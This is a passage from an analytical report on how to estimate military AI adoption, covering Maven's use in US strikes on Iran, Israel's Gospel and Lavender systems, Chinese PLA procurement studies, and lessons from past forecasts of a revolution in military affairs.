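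It is unknown how many of the 13,000 targets involved AI. Stanley said that Maven "helped" with the total, which could mean that a trained model found each target or that an officer viewed it on Maven's map. Emil Michael said in June that specialists drew up target lists "independent of AI", which is hard to reconcile with Kane and Chaudhry's account of Claude generating them. Under these conflicting accounts, AI proposed either most of the first day's targets or none of them.

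The evidence about Maven's accuracy predates the war. In 2024 tests by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The software has changed since then, and they found no record of how many of its identifications in Iran were correct. Attributing failures to AI also requires care. After a US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children, some observers suspected AI. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases.

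### A revolution in targeting or a faster air campaign

CSIS credits Maven with "enabling a revolution in military intelligence and targeting". But Steckler found no change in how America fights, and says the faster strikes brought no strategic success. He compares counting targets to counting sorties and bombs in the Vietnam War, a notoriously poor measure of whether the United States was winning.

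The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS is describing the work of a targeting staff, while Steckler is describing the course of a war. An air force could plan strikes with a hundredth of the people and still lose if bombing could not achieve its goals. The lack of strategic success is weak evidence for or against adoption, because Central Command could rely on Maven every day of a war that went badly.

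Steckler's other point, about how America fights, bears on the top adoption level. The combat record supports rating Maven as routinely used in Central Command's targeting, but it doesn't show that the command has reorganised itself around the software. Cutting targeting staff or ending training in the older method would be good evidence of that. So far, the example of a 20-person cell comes from an exercise.

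### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza raises the same questions, with less public evidence and more dispute. Nobody seriously disputes that the Israeli military uses Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The military promoted it on its own website in November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, who had led the military until that January, said that in the 2021 fighting an AI system, which reporters usually take to be Gospel, produced 100 targets a day, compared with the 50 a year that people had once produced. He said Israel attacked about half of the AI system's targets. His account is unusual because it gives both the number of targets proposed and the share struck. Kreps notes that experts suggest Gospel uses drone video, intercepted communications and patterns of behaviour, but public reporting does not confirm this.

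Lavender is a harder case because it concerns people. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported in April 2024 that the system had flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Kane and Chaudhry's summary, the officers estimated the error rate at 10 percent and said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. If those figures applied to everyone on the list, Lavender would have wrongly flagged about 3,700 people, and checking every name would have taken about 206 hours, or some five weeks of work for one person. The 37,000 figure counts people flagged, not strikes or deaths.

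The military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. It did not deny that the software exists, so the dispute is about what the software does and how carefully people check it. The officers' account of the reviews and the military's account of its rules can both be accurate, since busy officers can spend only 20 seconds on a check that the rules require.

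Whether Lavender counts as AI under the narrow definition depends on the first of those disagreements. *+972* reported that Lavender learned the traits of known militants from data and scored other people by them. If so, it was AI decision support in routine use during the war's first months. If it only matches records, as the military says, it is a database and doesn't count as AI, however many strikes followed from it. An analyst can reasonably conclude with high confidence that Gospel was routinely used, and that Lavender probably was. The officers who described Lavender had direct knowledge and gave consistent details, while the military's denial served its legal position. But the officers' anonymity is a reason to be less confident about Lavender than about Gospel.

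## Estimating adoption in closed militaries

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes no user counts or program budgets for AI. It hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there are no recent combat reports either. But PLA units advertise many of their purchases online, largely to reach commercial firms that have never worked with the military. These notices are good evidence of what units want, but weak evidence that they use it. CSET, the Georgetown centre, has built a series of studies on the notices, and American officials now use similar records as proof of what China's military is doing.

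### From a notice to an estimate

Analysts have to collect procurement notices early, because they disappear. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 whose originals are no longer online. It quotes them without references, partly because the documents are sensitive, so a reader who wants to check a quotation has to write to the researchers.

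Even a complete collection of public procurement notices can miss sensitive purchases. For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) gathered 66,207 notices that the PLA and state-owned defence companies posted between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About a quarter were marked confidential or secret. The share was 52 percent among notices stating a requirement, but only about 12 percent among notices announcing an award. Some of the sensitive requirements may never have led to a purchase. More likely, buyers often advertised a sensitive need but didn't announce the winner, in which case public award notices leave out most sensitive purchases.

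The next step is to filter by keyword, and the choice of keywords decides much of the result. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched 18,354 public equipment awards for 14 terms and found 523 matches. They removed 180 of these because "learning" had matched military education and "automatic" had matched ordinary machinery, which left 343, or 1.9 percent of the awards. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) flagged 1,617 tenders using the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence" in a database of more than 850,000 records, or about 0.2 percent. The tenfold gap probably reflects different keywords and denominators more than any difference in what the PLA was buying.

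After filtering, the remaining notices need to be classified by function. Fedasiuk and colleagues put 121 of their 343 contracts under intelligent and autonomous vehicles, 63 under intelligence and surveillance, 38 under maintenance and logistics, and 29 under information and electronic warfare. The largest group is also the most doubtful, because the notices rarely distinguish a remotely piloted aircraft from one that flies itself. Their examples of Chinese autonomous systems include the ASN-301, a copy of Israel's Harpy loitering munition, which homes in on radar signals. It counts as AI under the narrow definition only if its makers trained its recognition system on data. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by function because many were vague or covered several tasks. A compromise is to classify a random sample by hand and report how many notices were too vague to place.

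Analysts then have to separate requests from awards. For the same two years, CSET found more than 9,000 AI-related requests and 2,857 AI-related awards, or roughly one award for every three requests. This ratio is not a success rate, because one purchase can produce several requests (such as a statement of intent, a call for quotations and an open tender) and some awards never appear in public. To find the real rate, an analyst has to match each request to its award by unit and project title.

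A contract award does not prove that the military received the product. Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that the PLA "ostensibly received" what it had ordered. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents, and it describes such violations as common. Better evidence of adoption would be a notice that a unit has accepted the product, a repeat order, or a maintenance contract.

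CSET's filter for its award study removed much of this evidence. It classified project titles containing "maintenance", "drone battery" or "drone spare parts" as unrelated to AI, unless a language model disagreed and a person overruled the keyword list. That made sense for a study of who supplies AI, but a study of adoption should search for those terms, because units buy batteries and repairs for equipment they use.

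### What the CSET studies found

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines contract awards. The 2,090 awards that listed a price totalled $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000. One of the US Army's Titan trucks costs more than 90 times that average. State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions made up 11 of the top 15 winners, but companies with no declared state ownership won more contracts in total than either group.

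Chinese military AI awards rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent, but it is 20 percent by their own figures. The size of the increase since 2020 is unknown because nobody has run the same filter over both periods. The 2021 study found 343 awards in eight months of 2020, less than a third of the 2024 count, but it used 14 search terms. The later study used hundreds, and its definition covered data collection and any hardware that "may" support AI.

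The best-known spending figure, Fedasiuk and colleagues' estimate that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, rests on a weak assumption. They found that 1.9 percent of contracts were related to AI and applied that share to an equipment budget of about $86 billion. This assumes that AI contracts are as large as the average purchase, but much of the equipment budget goes to ships, aircraft and missiles, while the AI contracts averaged $240,000. The 343 AI contracts total about $82 million, or some $120 million over a full year. The researchers reasonably add that the most expensive projects are probably classified, so the true figure could be above or below $1.6 billion. They called their estimate a floor, but the method cannot establish one. They also wrote that "if" the estimate held, Chinese spending was probably on par with American spending. CSET's summary calls Chinese spending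 "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military" and leaves out the "if".

Procurement requests since 2025 name particular language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to translate, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of uncrewed vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that several defence companies have won contracts to build AI tools for the armed forces, so some of this demand has gone beyond requests.

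| Study | Sample | Main finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues (2021) | 343 AI awards out of 18,354, April to November 2020 | AI was 1.9% of public awards, with vehicles the largest group | Classified awards; whether "intelligent" products learned from data |
| McFaul and colleagues (2025) | 2,857 AI awards, 2023 and 2024 | Small contracts, spread over 1,560 winners | Classified awards; medical AI; many notices from early 2023 |
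| Probasco and colleagues (2026) | More than 9,000 AI requests, 2023 and 2024 | Broad experiments, often with deadlines of three to six months | Classified requests; major weapons; whether anything worked |
| McFaul and Bresnick (2026) | Selected requests, 2023 to 2026 | Demand for Chinese language models and American chips | Scale; awards and deliveries |

These records cover some kinds of AI better than others. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapon systems, which China buys from state-owned companies through channels that outsiders rarely see. A new missile with a trained target recogniser would probably never appear in the sample. Commercial software appears more often, but the record is still incomplete, because a unit could download DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen for free and run it on servers it already owns without publishing anything.

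### Parades, papers and encounters

Other signs can fill some of the gaps, though most concern early adoption levels. China's military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade shows that the vehicles exist, but spectators can't see whether a drone on a truck flies itself, and the organisers choose how many to display.

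Patents and academic papers are evidence of research. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese ones. How much a paper reveals about adoption depends partly on where its authors work. A university laboratory's paper on drone swarms is weak evidence of what the army uses, but officers in a numbered PLA unit who write about a tool may have access to it. Fedasiuk and colleagues found papers on adaptive electronic warfare from three such units, but the papers discussed what these systems could do.

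Chinese reports of exercises usually support the label "trialled" at most, for the reasons Kreps gives about exercises elsewhere. They would be stronger evidence of adoption if the same brigade mentioned the same tool in routine training a year later.

People who meet the PLA at sea and in the air are another source. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere for *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study of whether the PLA is ready for battle. A pilot who has flown near Chinese drones for years can tell whether they appear more often or react faster, but not whether a person or a program is steering them. Such accounts are most useful for checking whether equipment shown in parades has reached ordinary units.

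### When Chinese officers complain

The Chinese military press is frank about the PLA's weaknesses, including in AI. "Peace disease" is the PLA's own phrase for the complacency that comes from decades without war, and the "five incapables" are things that some commanders cannot do, such as judging a situation or making a decision. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found defence experts worrying about poor data and whether the systems could be trusted. Part of the data problem is lack of combat. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that the PLA has struggled to obtain the radar signatures it needs to train some target recognition systems.

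These complaints are informative because they go against the writers' interest in looking strong, and because they are written for Chinese officers, who would notice if they were false. They can also show how far adoption has gone. A writer who complains that there is no labelled data is probably describing a project that hasn't started. If the complaint is that operators ignore the software's advice, somebody has tried the software, and a warning that staff accept its answers without checking would suggest routine use.

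Complaints can mislead, too. They show what is holding adoption back, but not how far it has got. Pointing out shortcomings is an expected form of loyalty in a party-run army, and a researcher who writes that the PLA lacks good data may be asking for money to collect it. Journal articles can also be a year or two behind events. A Chinese analyst who had read only GAO reports and essays by serving American officers would have learned about years of bad data, slow approvals and distrust, but missed Maven's growth to 100,000 users.

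Official promises that officers will stay in charge describe policy, but they don't show how many headquarters use AI to prepare the options those officers choose from. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, writes that the PLA's newspaper has been making this promise for years and may no longer be able to keep it.

### A working estimate for China

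The evidence supports different ratings for the four kinds of software. Image recognition is probably in routine use in some intelligence units, since units and state companies were already ordering software to analyse satellite imagery in 2020. Decision support is trialled and may be fielded in some headquarters. Generative assistants are probably fielded in a few units. Onboard autonomy is the hardest to rate because the weapons most likely to have it are missing from the records. The safest public rating for it is "trialled".

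A reasonable estimate is an 85 percent chance that at least some PLA units were routinely using generative assistants by late 2026, and perhaps a 20 percent chance that most brigades were. The first figure is high because the PLA is very large and the models are free, capable and familiar to young officers, so somebody is almost certainly using one. The second is low because no public record shows a purchase for the whole force, and because units have to run the models on isolated networks, which requires local servers and staff. There is no evidence that any kind of AI has reached the top adoption level.

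### Each side quoting the other

In intelligence work, mirror-imaging usually means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. In military AI, it also takes the form of a loop in which each side cites the other's publicity as proof of a race and then publicises its own response.

On 12 October 2026 the Chinese military's news site, 中国军网, carried a PLA Daily article titled *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military drives its AI transformation with Maven"). The article says that the Pentagon's March memo formally made Maven a permanent program, and that the system is therefore past the stage of "technology demonstration". The memo only ordered that change, and nothing public confirms that officials completed it. The article relies on foreign media for its claims about Maven's performance in combat. It says that in Iran the system screened more than 1,000 key targets, cut the time from detection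 to strike to minutes and assessed the damage automatically. An American who cited the article as independent confirmation that Maven works would be citing Western reporting repeated in a Chinese newspaper.

The article also lists two weaknesses of Maven: it becomes less accurate when an enemy uses jamming or camouflage, and it can give commanders more information than they can absorb. These criticisms may be right, and they may also be a safe way to raise problems that the PLA has with its own systems.

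The American half of the loop starts with a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence. According to McFaul and Bresnick, the range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Their article appeared two days before a House committee was to discuss limits on China's access to American chips. They argued for such limits and wrote that the PLA was "actively adopting" and "deploying" commercial models, although their evidence was mostly requests like this one. Near the end, they acknowledged that the documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

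In November 2026 two House committees published a report on the subject. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises it as showing that the PLA is "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training. The next sentence says the military "sought" servers able to run the models. The summary also quotes "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so the claim about cyber ranges probably goes back at least partly to the Anhui notice. If so, a request was reported as actual use twenty months later, without any new evidence that the range exists. The committees' chairmen were calling for wider restrictions on Chinese AI models, which gave them a reason to emphasise Chinese military use, just as the PLA Daily has reasons to show its readers a formidable rival.

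The remedy is to trace each claim to its original document, count that document once, and rate it on the same scale regardless of country. A US Air Force request for a cyber range with a chatbot would count as "announced" at most, and so should a comparable PLA request. This caution applies only to estimates of present use, because an exaggerated picture of a rival can still lead to real purchases. Probasco and colleagues found that many PLA requests aim to counter American strengths at sea and in space.

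The older kind of mirror-imaging also causes trouble. Morris (2026) reports in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that people at a conference and in wargames repeatedly asked how China would react to some American move. That question makes it easy to overlook Chinese plans that have other causes. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA wants decision support partly because it doubts the judgement of its own officers. If they are right, senior headquarters may adopt it first and use it to supervise their subordinates, and an analyst looking for a Chinese Maven with accounts in every brigade could miss it.

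### Russia, and what has changed since 2024

Russia is nearly as secretive as China, but its war leaves evidence that censors can't remove. Components found in Russian wrecks, along with Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U drone, support a rating of "fielded in small numbers" for Russia's onboard autonomy. They provide almost no information about software in Russian headquarters.

A comparison of defence AI in 25 countries, published in 2024, gives a baseline for Russia and Ukraine. In late 2023 and early 2024, the two were using AI for nearly the same purposes, from analysing data to guiding precision weapons. Across all 25 countries, AI was most common in uncrewed systems and surveillance, and about half used it for maintenance and logistics. Most were running experiments or single projects, few of which had become official programs. None had abandoned the principle that a person stays in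 control. The comparison probably overstates how widespread these uses were, because it sometimes treated one project as a national priority.

Three things have changed since then. More than a million Americans now use language models as office software, and the models regularly appear in PLA requests. The comparison mentions them in China mainly as an experiment in controlling drone swarms. The United States has used AI decision support throughout a major air campaign. Russia has deployed the V2U, which would break the principle of human control if Ukrainian intelligence has described it correctly.

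One warning from the comparison still applies to China. Estonia, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan all had advanced digital economies but struggled to turn that strength into military AI. China's excellent commercial models make it easier for the PLA to adopt AI, but they are not evidence that it has done so.

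## What earlier military technology forecasts got wrong

The Pentagon got the idea that information technology was about to transform war partly from the Soviet military. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Soviet officers, above all Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, wrote that new sensors and accurate long-range weapons would soon let conventional forces do work that had once required nuclear weapons. They called this a military-technical revolution, and it worried them because the Americans were ahead in electronics. In the early 1990s the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon staff that studies long-term military competition, concluded that a revolution in military affairs (RMA) was probably under way, and the department's leaders soon agreed, as the strategist Andrew Krepinevich recalled in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology,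 2003).

The 1991 Gulf War seemed to confirm forecasts that new technology would transform warfare. A US-led coalition drove a large Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Television showed bombs flying into chosen buildings, but this footage was not representative, because only 7 percent of the bombs in the air campaign were precision-guided.

People on both sides of the argument that followed wrote down what they expected and why, and enough time has passed to score them.

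### What the optimists claimed

Cebrowski and Garstka (1998), a vice admiral and a civilian adviser, gave the revolution in military affairs its best-known theory. In *Network Centric Warfare*, they argued that linking sensors, commanders and weapons in one network would replace slow wars of attrition with much faster fighting, in which units coordinate with each other without waiting for orders. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes, a Marine colonel, understood them to be predicting total dominance over enemies who would have no choice but to submit, and objected that they had drawn much of their support from business case studies.

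Garstka and a co-author later reduced the theory to four steps, which RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, quoted in a 2005 study. According to the theory, a well-networked force shares information better. Sharing improves the information and gives everyone the same picture of the battle. This common picture lets units coordinate themselves and commanders act faster. Together these changes "dramatically increase mission effectiveness". All four steps have to hold for the conclusion to follow. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding in a given kind of battle, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time.

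Official claims were bolder, and some had dates. In 1997 the Air Force said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and target "anything of consequence" on Earth in near real time. *Joint Vision 2010*, from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that by 2010 US forces should be able to fight their most intense operations without relying on massed forces. The Air Force's claim is specific enough to check, but the one in *Joint Vision 2010* is much harder to check because the United States has not fought an equally powerful military since, and the document did not say how few troops would count as not massed.

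### What the sceptics answered

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, argued in a 1996 article that technology alone did not explain the outcome of the Gulf War. Many Iraqi crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and their sentries often failed to warn them of the American advance. In computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses were much heavier when analysts corrected the Iraqi mistakes, and also when they kept the mistakes but removed some American equipment. Biddle concluded that advanced weapons greatly increase the damage caused by an unskilled enemy's mistakes, but do much less against troops who use cover, spread out and support one another. He later made this skill, which he called force employment, the centre of a general theory of battle. If he was right, a forecaster who projected the results of 1991 onto every future opponent was bound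 to be too optimistic.

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution disputed the technical side of the argument in *Beware the "RMA'nia!"*, written in the late 1990s. He accepted that computers were improving very quickly, but said that engines, armour, missile defence and mine detection were not. A network can also pass on only what its sensors detect. In 1991 smoke, dust and bad weather blinded many sensors, and even good airborne radars had trouble telling tanks from trucks. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general whom O'Hanlon quoted, said "We had information dominance in Somalia," but during the US operation in Mogadishu a few years after 1991, American forces located and destroyed only about 2 of the 60 mortars firing.

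O'Hanlon expected the Air Force's claim to hold for tanks and ships but not for soldiers among civilians or weapons in caves and trucks. The deadline for the claim passed at the end of 2025, and his objection has held up. Israel searched Gaza for two years without finding all the hostages, although the strip is only some 40 kilometres long and was under constant surveillance.

### Fighters with and without a data link

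The best evidence for network-centric warfare comes from training flights. In the mid-1990s, at Congress's request, the US Air Force compared F-15 pilots who could share information only by voice radio with F-15 pilots who also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that any member of the group has detected. In more than 12,000 sorties, flown by day and by night, two to eight F-15s at a time fought equal or larger formations of up to 16 opponents. A radar aircraft guided the F-15s in every case, and the opponents' equipment stayed the same.

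| Conditions | Opponents shot down per F-15 lost, voice only | With voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

In daylight, the F-15s lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 opponents they shot down when they had only voice communication, and about 12 when they had Link 16.

RAND explained why the Link 16 data link helped fighter pilots. Over the radio, a controller can describe about three aircraft every ten seconds, and the pilot has to turn each description into a mental map. At fighter speeds, a position that is ten seconds old is almost useless. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each able to carry one aircraft's position, and it shows the positions on a screen. Pilots told RAND that this left them more time to choose tactics. Wingmen, who had mostly protected their leader, could also attack.

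The kill ratios are strong evidence because the trial was large and changed one main thing. RAND's explanation for them is weaker, because it rests on a model of a single engagement, formal interviews with two pilots, and conversations with four more. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski ran, sponsored the study, and Garstka was its project monitor, so the theory's inventors were funding and overseeing a test of their own theory. This conflict of interest casts less doubt on the kill ratios, because the Air Force had collected them years earlier.

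The larger problem is how well the result applies outside air combat. RAND chose air combat partly because it involves few aircraft in fairly simple situations. Aircraft have few places to hide, radar can detect most of what matters, and the opponents in the trial had no data link of their own. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, published an account saying the trial had substantiated the power of information sharing in air-to-air combat. That is a fair reading, but it would not be fair to use the same numbers to forecast how well a networked infantry company would do in a city, where its main difficulty is finding the enemy.

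### How networked the army was in Iraq

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 should have been the theory's big test, but the Army's one fully digitised division, the 4th Infantry Division, missed it. Turkey refused to let the division cross its territory, and the division's equipment was still at sea when the war began. The invading forces had about 1,200 Blue Force Trackers, satellite terminals that show the positions of friendly vehicles on a map, mostly in commanders' vehicles and helicopters.

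A single division had thousands of vehicles, so only a few percent of all vehicles in the invasion had a Blue Force Tracker terminal. The share was far higher among company commanders in the leading Army units. Whether the army counted as networked therefore depends on which group is counted, and a report that "the force" had Blue Force Tracker was true almost only of its leaders.

The terminals were also much better at showing friendly forces than enemy ones. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, whose battalion captured a bridge over the Euphrates southwest of Baghdad, said afterwards that he had almost no warning of the Iraqi counterattack that hit his troops that night, one of the largest of the war. His superiors may have known more, but the information did not reach his battalion.

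In his foreword to the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski wrote that progress was evident in Afghanistan and Iraq, though a great deal of work remained. Krepinevich, who believed in the revolution, was more careful about the evidence. He wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the time between finding a target and attacking it had fallen from days in 1991 to hours or minutes in 2003. But he also wrote that the Iraqi army had old tanks and no air support and might have lost to the German army of 1940. The United States would almost certainly have beaten that opponent with or without a network, so its victory is weak evidence that the network worked. The faster strikes are better evidence, but only of a change in one part of the war.

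### Future Combat Systems

The Army tried to put all of network-centric theory into practice at once through its Future Combat Systems programme. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* lists the programme with the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship among the purchases that this thinking influenced. The Army planned to design a complete brigade from scratch, with 14 to 18 kinds of manned vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and weapons, all joined by one wireless network. After the programme collapsed, the Army's head of acquisition asked for an outside post-mortem, which became RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012).

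In October 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, said that he wanted to be able to put a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, a division within 120 hours and five divisions within 30 days. Most of the design of the Army's Future Combat Systems programme followed from those targets. The vehicles had to fit into C-130 transport aircraft, which meant weighing less than 20 tons, about a third of the weight of an Abrams tank. Vehicles that light could not carry heavy armour, so crews would have to protect themselves by using better information to see the enemy first and shoot first. For that they needed a larger mobile network than any the Army had built, running on radios that another programme was still developing.

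RAND found that the two most important capabilities planned for the Army's Future Combat Systems, vehicles that fit into a C-130 and real-time intelligence about the enemy, had the weakest technical evidence behind them. Army planners had first explored the ideas in wargames set around 2025. Those games were meant to raise questions, but people came to treat them as validation, even though a game whose rules assume that the sensors work can't test whether they will. The Army then shortened the timetable. Full development began in May 2003, with the first brigade due to be ready for action in December 2010.

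Pentagon rules called for critical technologies to reach level 6 on the nine-point readiness scale before development began. In the Army's Future Combat Systems program, independent reviewers found that 13 of 55 critical technologies had reached that level in 2004. Five years later, after the Army had dropped some from the list, 36 of 44 had. One requirement was that a vehicle run its sensors and radios for at least eight hours with the engine off. The official readiness assessment in 2003 accepted that lithium-ion batteries could do this, but the battery that fit inside the vehicle would have lasted two to five minutes, about 1 percent of the requirement at best. The program's software grew to 63 million lines of code, about three times as much as the F-35 fighter needed.

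In May 2003 the programme's first brigade was planned for seven years and seven months later. By December 2007 the planned date had moved to August 2015, seven years and eight months away. The programme had reported progress throughout, but by its own estimate it was no closer to a usable brigade. An analyst can check any long programme for this problem by recording how far off the finish is at each official update.

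Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan killed soldiers who could not see the enemy before the explosion, and the military spent $25 billion on heavily armoured trucks. RAND concluded that no tactical intelligence the Army could then achieve would substitute for physical protection. Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the same reason, among others, when he announced the end of the Army's Future Combat Systems programme in April 2009, after the Army had spent about $14 billion on it. He also cited unanswered questions about the design of the programme's vehicles, its lack of any role for the new armoured trucks, and contract fees he thought unattractive.

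Parts of Future Combat Systems survived for a while. The Army planned to give seven infantry brigades a package of small drones, ground robots, sensors, a missile launcher and a network kit, and it started a separate project for a new combat vehicle. By the time RAND published its findings, only a few items in the package were still in development. RAND, working for the Army, judged that the Army's intentions had been largely right and its execution had not. That may be generous, but the failure does not show that networks are useless. Link 16 worked because it was added to fighters that already flew and fought well, whereas Future Combat Systems removed the armour first and counted on the network to replace it.

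### A sceptic marks his own forecasts

Forecasters seldom revisit their old predictions, but O'Hanlon did in 2018, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*. In a book published in 2000, he had sorted 29 military technologies by how much he expected them to advance over the next 20 years. He expected "moderate" improvements of up to about 20 percent in 19 of them and "high" improvements of roughly 50 to 100 percent in eight. He rated only two, computer hardware and software, as "revolutionary", meaning that forces would be able to do important things on the battlefield that they could not previously attempt.

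| Category | Technologies | Rating held | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 7 | 4 | 2 (chemical, biological) | 1 (radar) |
| Computers and communications | 4 | 2 | 2 (radio, laser links) | 0 |
| Projectiles, propulsion and platforms | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 (missiles, robotics) |
| Other weapons | 8 | 5 | 3 (radio-frequency, nonlethal, biological) | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 19 | 7 | 3 |

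Physics set most of the limits on sensors. Light and radar still don't travel far through water or metal, and O'Hanlon found detectors for germs and nerve agents nearly as slow and bulky as before. Radar improved more than he had expected, helped by software that picks out moving vehicles. The number of transistors on a computer chip rose from about 10 million in 2000 to more than a billion in 2015, but the radios meant to carry the data improved much less, and soldiers still used models from the previous century. Ships, engines, fuels and rockets advanced slowly, as he had predicted. Lasers and electric guns progressed in laboratories but had little effect on the fighting.

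O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus for forecasts that were right about 19 of 29 technologies, or 66 percent. By his own revised ratings, a forecaster who had written "moderate" beside every technology would have been right about 24, or 83 percent, but would have missed computer hardware, computer software and robotics, the three that changed the most. Counting correct forecasts therefore rewards predicting moderate change for everything, and anyone scoring forecasts of military AI should give more weight to the few large changes than to the many small ones. None of O'Hanlon's eight "high" forecasts was right. Seven of those technologies changed less than he predicted, and robotics changed more.

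O'Hanlon underrated robotics in his earlier forecasts because he looked at technologies one at a time. Small processors, better sensors and satellite links each improved, and together they made drones far more useful than he could have predicted from any one of them. The wars after 2001 then gave the military an urgent reason to use drones. By 2018 the Pentagon had some 20,000 unmanned vehicles, according to his *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*. His other large mistake was missing the danger that arose as militaries put computers into almost everything they owned without working out how an enemy might break in.

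He concluded from these errors that it is easier to forecast inventions than what armed forces will do with them. His marks need some caution because he was grading his own work, using loose categories, two years before the forecast period ended. They also measure how far technologies advanced, not how many units used them.

### What officers thought

Thomas Mahnken and James FitzSimonds surveyed American officers' attitudes to the revolution in military affairs (RMA) in the early 2000s. Officers tended to welcome new technology and to think it would make US forces more effective, but they were much less convinced that their own services needed to change radically. Someone reading only the speeches of the time would have expected officers to be eager to reorganise.

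An officer who believes AI will transform war may still want to keep the battalion as it is and only add better computers. Surveys of enthusiasm are therefore weak evidence about the top adoption level. Asking officers what they would give up to pay for the technology would provide better evidence.

### When the doubters were wrong

Sceptics also made mistakes, the largest of them about drones. Even in 2018, after raising his rating of robotics to "revolutionary", O'Hanlon described drones as important but confined to niches, and said they had generally not displaced earlier systems. That was a reasonable description of the American military at the time. Seven years later, Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council attributed 60 percent of Russian losses to small first-person-view drones alone.

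*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, a 2022 article in *International Security* by Antonio Calcara and four colleagues, studied the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It argued that drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic jamming and that their users needed a good deal of skill and support. For the large drones that had made headlines in those wars, this held up fairly well in Ukraine, where Turkish-made Bayraktars became much less prominent once Russia had organised its air defences. But the drones that unexpectedly spread were hobby-sized aircraft, a kind the forecast was not about, which cost a few hundred dollars and which an army could afford to lose by the thousand.

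In the late 1990s, O'Hanlon cited the weak link between computers and economic growth as a reason to doubt that computers would transform war. Economists later credited information technology with much of the rise in American productivity that was beginning at the time. His evidence was accurate when he collected it, but it came from a period when organisations were still learning to use computers.

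Both errors follow a pattern that could easily recur with AI. An analyst correctly reports that a tool disappoints, then assumes that the next version, a cheaper version or a more experienced user will disappoint too. Maven's 60 percent accuracy in the Army's 2024 tests is a fair measure of the software at that time, but a poor basis for forecasting its performance in 2028.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

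The network that supporters of the revolution in military affairs (RMA) wanted depended on equipment that only armed forces needed, such as secure radios that would work among thousands of moving vehicles. The Army had to pay to develop this equipment and wait for it to work. AI companies build their models mainly for civilian customers, and armies can buy or download them. GenAI.mil could reach more than a million people within two months because those people already had computers.

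Military AI is cheap to copy, so a failed trial costs little. The US Army spent $14 billion on Future Combat Systems before anyone could be sure that it would not work. By contrast, an army can buy a thousand of The Fourth Law's $300 guidance modules for $300,000, fire them all in a month and decide whether to order more. Rivals can do the same, which makes it harder for any one country to keep a lead and more likely that AI will spread in places analysts are not watching.

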